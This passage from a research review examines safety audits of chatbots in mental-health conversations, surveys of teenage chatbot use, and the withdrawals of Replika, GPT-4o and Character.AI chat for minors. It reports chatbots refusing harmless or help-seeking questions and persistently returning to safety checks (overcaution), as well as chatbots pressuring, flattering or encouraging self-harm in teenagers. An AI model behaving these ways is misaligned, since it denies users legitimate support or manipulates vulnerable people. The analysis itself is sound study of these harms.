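In McBain's study, ChatGPT and Claude answered all of the very-low-risk questions, which is somewhat reassuring. But 404 Media reports that the chatbots did not readily answer questions from users directly seeking therapeutic help. A person could therefore get a statistic about suicide more easily than advice on finding support.

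In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' tests on refusal in mental health, models showed the desired behaviour in 83.6% of the conversations that checked for it. The other 16.4% includes missing empathy and missing crisis resources as well as unanswered harmless questions, so the rate of needless refusal is probably lower than 16.4%. None of these audits gives a separate rate for harmless questions about sexuality or history, so they can't show whether ITIF is right to warn that companies will refuse questions about sexual orientation.

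None of these audits separately counted replies that offered only a hotline number. The closest figure comes from the scripted conversations about suicide, where about 27% of first replies did not ask whether the user was safe, although nearly all of them named a crisis line or another specific resource. Some of those replies may still have been kind and useful.

Repeated concern also has a downside. After the user asked to talk about medieval history, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 91% of its replies. Such persistence is easier to defend when someone has just said they intend to die than when they have expressed a vague wish not to wake up. Chatbots made some allowance for this difference, as the odds of their returning to the referral were ten times higher after a user had stated an intent to act.

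*CompanionBench* (2026) gives its lowest mark both for encouraging dependence and for a cold refusal that tells the user to consult a professional. The test by Liao and colleagues can record a conversation as free of harmful behaviour even if the user received no adequate support. A company that trained its model to pass only that kind of test might produce a chatbot that scores as safe but is useless to a user in distress.

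### How far human raters agree

Experts disagree about dangerous replies, and more deeply about chatbots' relationships with users. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 single replies from four models on eight five-point scales. The researchers measured how consistently the psychiatrists told better replies from worse ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.40 is poor. Agreement was 0.19 on the severity of potential harm, 0.16 on its likelihood, and 0.09 on whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. The margins of error overlap, so these scores alone don't prove that boundaries are harder to judge.

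The psychiatrists' average marks are stronger evidence. The strictest and most lenient differed by 1.7 points on boundaries and 1.2 on empathy, but by less than 0.8 on each of the other scales, including both scales for harm. One psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. More training in using the scale wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it was about what the rule should be.

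*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) finds the same difficulty with flattery. The same sentence can be proper empathy in one conversation and harmful agreement in another, so a better detector won't help until someone decides where the boundary between the two lies. This is a serious problem for New York's ban on flattery.

Raters agree much more often when the question is about a specific act. In the scripted conversations about suicide, two AI judges agreed in 98.6% of cases on whether a reply recommended outside help. A human rater and an AI judge agreed on 91% of judgments across ten items, including whether the chatbot presented itself as the user's support. The researchers had dropped items with poor agreement, which inflates that figure. Still, an auditor could probably check Hinduja's list of prohibited acts more consistently than a general standard of healthy boundaries.

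Most scores in this field now come from AI judges, which may be too generous. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* compared three older models' ratings of 48 replies to suicidal people with experts' ratings. The models ranked the replies in nearly the same order as the experts but rated most as more appropriate than the experts did. If newer judges have the same bias, they may rank chatbots accurately but underestimate how often the chatbots fail.

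### Invented users and real ones

An audit measures what a chatbot writes, not how its replies affect users. A harmful reply may not affect a user who ignores it, and raters can't see from a transcript whether a kind one has deepened a user's dependence. Failure rates therefore can't be converted into numbers of people harmed, and halving a model's failure rate doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

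The invented users also differ from real ones. In the script about declining help, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one she can talk to. Nguyen and colleagues found such claims in only five transcripts of real conversations with companion apps. Their volunteers were adults, and few may have been in crisis, so such claims may be more common among the people the script is meant to represent. Clinicians, but no teenagers, judged whether the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* sounded real.

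Leaving out the app matters most when testing the newest safeguards. Mock and colleagues tested models with a prompt resembling OpenAI's rules, not ChatGPT for Teens itself, so their results don't account for the product's classifiers, parental alerts or human reviewers. Teenagers using the product may be better protected than the figures suggest.

The short length of the tests has the opposite effect. Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT for months, but the two largest tests of crisis conversations described here stop after about 20 exchanges. *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven days of use, with 25 prompts in all.

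## Surveys, usage records and withdrawn companions

Unlike simulated tests, surveys and usage records cover real people, some of whom have confided in a chatbot for months. But these people chose to use a chatbot and were not assigned one, so the data are better evidence of who uses chatbots, and for what, than of how chatbots affect them.

### What teenagers use chatbots for

McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 of the same ages, and Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* summarises their results. Common Sense Media asked the same age group about "AI companions", and CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives the main figures. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI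 Chatbots* (2026) covers people aged 12 to 21.

| Survey | What young people reported | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Finding information | 57% |
| McClain and colleagues | Casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Florida Atlantic University | Friendship | About 36% |
| Florida Atlantic University | Emotional or mental health support | About 30% |
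| RAND | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| CSBA | Any use of an AI companion | 72% |

Hinduja and Patchin reported friendship (60.1%) and support (49.2%) as shares of chatbot users. The table converts these to shares of all teenagers, 60.2% of whom had tried a chatbot.

The surveys disagree too much to give a single count. Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, but Pew found that only 64% had used any chatbot at all. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media's figure includes teenagers who used an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT for role play, casual chat or social practice, which explains part of the difference. Depending on the survey question, a rule about friendship or emotional support would affect between one in eight and one in three teenagers. A broad restriction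 on information could affect more than half.

RAND's figure for the share of young people who use chatbots when distressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, and most of these users had told nobody about it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 92% of them found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and that the researchers warned this might reflect the chatbots' flattery more than good advice.

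Parents see only part of their teenagers' chatbot use. In Pew's survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts on parents' and teenagers' Reddit forums, found that parents mentioned emotional support less often than teenagers did. A safeguard that relies on parents to choose the right settings will therefore miss many of the conversations it is meant for.

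Some children ask chatbots for help with subjects that a filter might block. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17. Those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as those who had been bullied online. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any sexual subject would turn these children away.

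Protections written only for minors don't cover adults, who use chatbots for support at similar rates. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten American adults does so, and one in five of those under 30.

### The harms teenagers report

Hinduja and Patchin also asked about 13 kinds of harmful experience, and 47.1% reported at least one. The university's summary describes this figure both as a share of users and as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) describes it as a share of users. This is more plausible, because if it were a share of all the teenagers surveyed, 78% of users would have reported a harmful experience.

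The reported experiences included:

- a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable (32.3%)
- feeling manipulated or pressured by the chatbot (23.1%)
- false information about the teenager (17%)
- encouragement of illegal acts, risky activities, self-harm or suicidal thoughts (13% to 19%, depending on the behaviour)

The first two concern how the chatbot treated the teenager, so a filter on dangerous subjects would miss both. Restrictions on either interaction or information could cover encouragement of self-harm.

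These figures need caution because the teenagers decided for themselves what counted as pressure or encouragement, and researchers can't check survey answers against a transcript. Some teenagers also give extreme answers to surveys for fun, which can greatly inflate estimates of uncommon experiences. Boys and heterosexual teenagers reported many harms at higher rates, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. The youngest respondents, aged 13, reported some of the highest rates. If accurate, this result is a reason to set stronger defaults for younger teenagers than for 17-year-olds.

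### What young people type

Maheux and colleagues analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025, so the study did not rely on memory. The data came from Aura, a parental monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. The researchers grouped everything a user typed into one app on one day, and a language model sorted these 42,355 "app-days" by theme. An app-day could have several themes.

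| Theme | Share of app-days |
|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
| Sexual role play | 15% |
| General role play | 9% |
| Romantic role play | 8% |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% |

Friend-like conversation, which many interaction restrictions target, was less common than sexual role play. Violence and sexual or romantic role play made up a larger share of younger users' app-days, and users typed the most words on days that involved violence. A company has reason to stop sexual role play with a child both because the material is forbidden and because the relationship is intimate.

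These percentages count days, not children, so one child who role-plays every evening can count for more than dozens who ask for help with algebra. The sample comes from families who installed monitoring software, and it leaves out chatbots inside apps such as Snapchat. The data include only the user's side of each conversation, so they can't show whether a chatbot refused.

### What companies' records show

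Companies have records of both sides of users' conversations with their chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share showed signs of suicidal planning. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai, a service for adults, were for these emotional or personal purposes. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

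Questionnaires produce far higher figures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. The gap between 0.15% and 76% comes largely from different thresholds, since OpenAI looked for strong signs in a week's messages and the 76% includes mild reliance. Neither figure measures how many users have let a chatbot displace other support, and outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's figure with a different threshold.

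### Posts about dependence

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for support or creative play, and described lost sleep, falling grades, strained relationships and relapses after trying to quit.

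*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study, drew on 3,930 posts that a language model judged relevant to teenagers. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to confess to a crush. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. A third had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Knowing that the companion was software did not prevent guilt or grief, which supports Fraser and colleagues' doubts about reminders that a chatbot is not human.

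These samples are skewed toward problems. For the smaller study, the researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so a teenager who used the app happily for an hour a week had little chance of appearing. The larger study's scoring system gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress. People also tend to post when something has gone wrong. The posts show what dependence can be like, but the share of posts that mention a problem does not indicate what share of users have it.

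*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the roles that AI companions play, using 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. Users described AI soulmates and romantic partners in terms of attachment and comfort, but signs of disruption to daily life were more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If this pattern is real, a rule against romantic language would miss some of the companions that interfere most with users' lives. The pattern may also come from what people write about, since someone who uses an AI coach to meet goals is more likely to mention failing to meet them. The sample from Character.AI's forum included only posts that had scored well with readers, which may favour dramatic stories.

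### Replika in 2023

Replika's removal of erotic role play is an old case for this technology, but researchers measured the reaction in unusual detail. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning, and companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

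Replika restricted sexual content, but many users experienced the change as rejection by a partner. When sexual content is part of a relationship, filtering it also changes the relationship.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of daily posts grew by 11 percentage points. It did not grow over the same weeks in 2022, or after a different Replika update later in 2023. Because the update followed a regulator's order rather than a shift in users' moods, the study offers better evidence of cause than most studies of companions.

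The researchers used software to classify the emotions in posts and did not diagnose anyone. People with complaints also had more reason to post. The data end less than four weeks after the change, and in late March Replika let users who had joined before February restore the old version. The study therefore can't show whether the distress would have faded, or whether some users would eventually have been better off.

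In a separate survey, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. The average for losing their companion was 64, higher than for a favourite app, brand or car but lower than for a pet (75). The researchers recruited these users through Replika's own forums, where devoted users gather.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin had used, from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying users protested, and OpenAI restored their access within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

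Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o during the first removal of GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts under the hashtag, up to the end of March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. The posts came from a committed campaign, so these figures don't measure how the hundreds of millions of other ChatGPT users felt. Most of them may not have noticed the withdrawal.

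Loss-like reactions were weaker than in Replika's case. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a comparison of posts about the two events. Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that they had lost their companion entirely. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by users who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to.

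Protest of this kind may show that GPT-4o gave people something valuable, or that it had made them dependent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who takes the second view and treats users' attachment as a safety problem in itself, because it leads them to oppose the model's replacement. Counting angry posts can't show which view is right, because users would be angry in either case.

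### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI had fully ended open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. In *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones reported teenagers' reactions as the ban began. But no published study appears to have measured how these teenagers fared afterwards, how many moved to other services, or whether any slept better or saw more of their friends.

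The ban's reach is also uncertain. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls the company's age enforcement weak and reports anecdotally that young people still get in. The ban also ended harmless uses along with risky ones. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who studied young users object that it stopped those users' creative and playful experiments.

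Some posts in Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's study describe what users can lose under an age restriction. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual material but objected to losing comfort and creative play as well. The researchers inferred ages from the text, so some of these users may have been adults.

### Moving elsewhere, and quitting

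Whether withdrawing a companion protects its users depends partly on what they turn to next. Some users in the same study copied old conversations into another account, and one built a replacement platform with AI coding tools. Another user thought a character recreated on a different service would not feel like the same companion. Users of China's retired companions described similar difficulties.

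In Wu's study, only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. People who had settled on another chatbot had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the low share doesn't mean few people switched. Nobody has published a count of how many users switched, or data on whether they chose safer services.

The best evidence that restrictions help users is thin. Some of the teenagers in the Character.AI posts cut back or quit when the platform introduced restrictions that frustrated them, and others did so after returning to friends and offline activities. This suggests that making a companion less appealing can help some heavy users leave. But the researchers had searched for people who were struggling to stop, and it's impossible to tell from the posts how they fared later.

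Distress after a companion is withdrawn proves neither that the withdrawal was a mistake nor that the companion was harmful. People who give up smoking often feel worse for weeks but are healthier a year later, and people also grieve for good friends. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes distress as an expected response to the sudden loss of a digital support service and warns of more extreme risks for a few users, such as those with delusional attachments. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds associations between such disruptions, users' existing vulnerabilities and their distress, but no proof of cause.

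### Withholding information about methods

These surveys and withdrawals don't test the narrowest information restriction, withholding details of suicide methods. The youth studies described in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* used invented teenagers, so they measured what chatbots wrote but not its effects on real people. The closest evidence on outcomes comes from news coverage.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined studies of suicide rates before and after news reports. Suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting about suicide was not associated with a rise.

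The second figure may count against the argument that facts available elsewhere are not worth withholding. Most readers had presumably heard of the methods before, so the reports may have done harm by bringing a method to mind at a bad moment, which a chatbot can also do when talking to one person.

However, news coverage differs from private conversation. A celebrity's death reaches millions of people at once, and some of them identify with the person who died. The researchers compared death rates across whole populations, so they could not separate the effect of reporting the method from the effect of the rest of the story. A newspaper reader also comes across a method without looking for it, while a chatbot user may have asked. The review therefore supports a rule that a chatbot must never introduce a method more strongly than a rule that it must refuse when a user names one. The case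 for refusing rests more on the danger of tailored detail, and on the fact that a suicidal crisis often passes if nothing makes it easier to act.

Stories of coping seem to have the opposite effect. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation and help-seeking attitudes and intentions* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2022) combined randomised trials in which people read or watched accounts of someone getting through a suicidal crisis. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly among participants who were already vulnerable, but their willingness to seek help did not clearly change. The trials did not measure suicide attempts.

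A chatbot has never survived a crisis, so it can't honestly tell such a story as its own. It could pass on a real person's account while withholding the dangerous detail. Nobody knows whether a story would help as much in a chat window, where a user can argue with it, but the trials give a company some reason to offer more than a refusal. *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* (Schleider and Morris, 2026) also argues that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing to meet a teenager's immediate needs. It recommends that chatbots connect young people with support that researchers have tested.

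A direct test would compare self-harm among users before and after a company tightened its rules on information about self-harm methods. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

### Which came first

Surveys often find that heavy users of companions are lonelier than other people. Lonely people may seek out companions, companions may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a family breakdown, may cause both. The first explanation has some support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice. Many of them were presumably struggling before they asked. But Fraser and colleagues note that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, so it can't explain every attachment.

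The first two explanations can both be true, and a single survey can't tell them apart. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers and a tenth of the others start using a companion, which makes 180 users. At the start, 100 of the 180 users are lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%).

Now suppose the companion relieves loneliness for 30 users and causes it in 10. Then 80 users are lonely, or 44%. The companion has done more good than harm, but its users are still more than three times as likely to be lonely as non-users. If it relieves loneliness for 10 and causes it in 30, the figure is 67%. A researcher who surveys users only afterwards can't tell from either percentage whether the companion helped, because nobody recorded that 56% were lonely before they used it.

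Surveying the same people repeatedly would supply the missing baseline, though a worsening home life could still increase both companion use and loneliness. Sudden changes imposed from outside, such as Replika's, are more informative. Character.AI's ban is another, because users a few months under 18 lost open-ended chat while those a few months over 18 kept it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so comparing their sleep, loneliness and self-harm before and after November 2025 could show the ban's effects. Teenagers who had lied about their age would make the comparison less accurate, and researchers would need the company's help to find the users.
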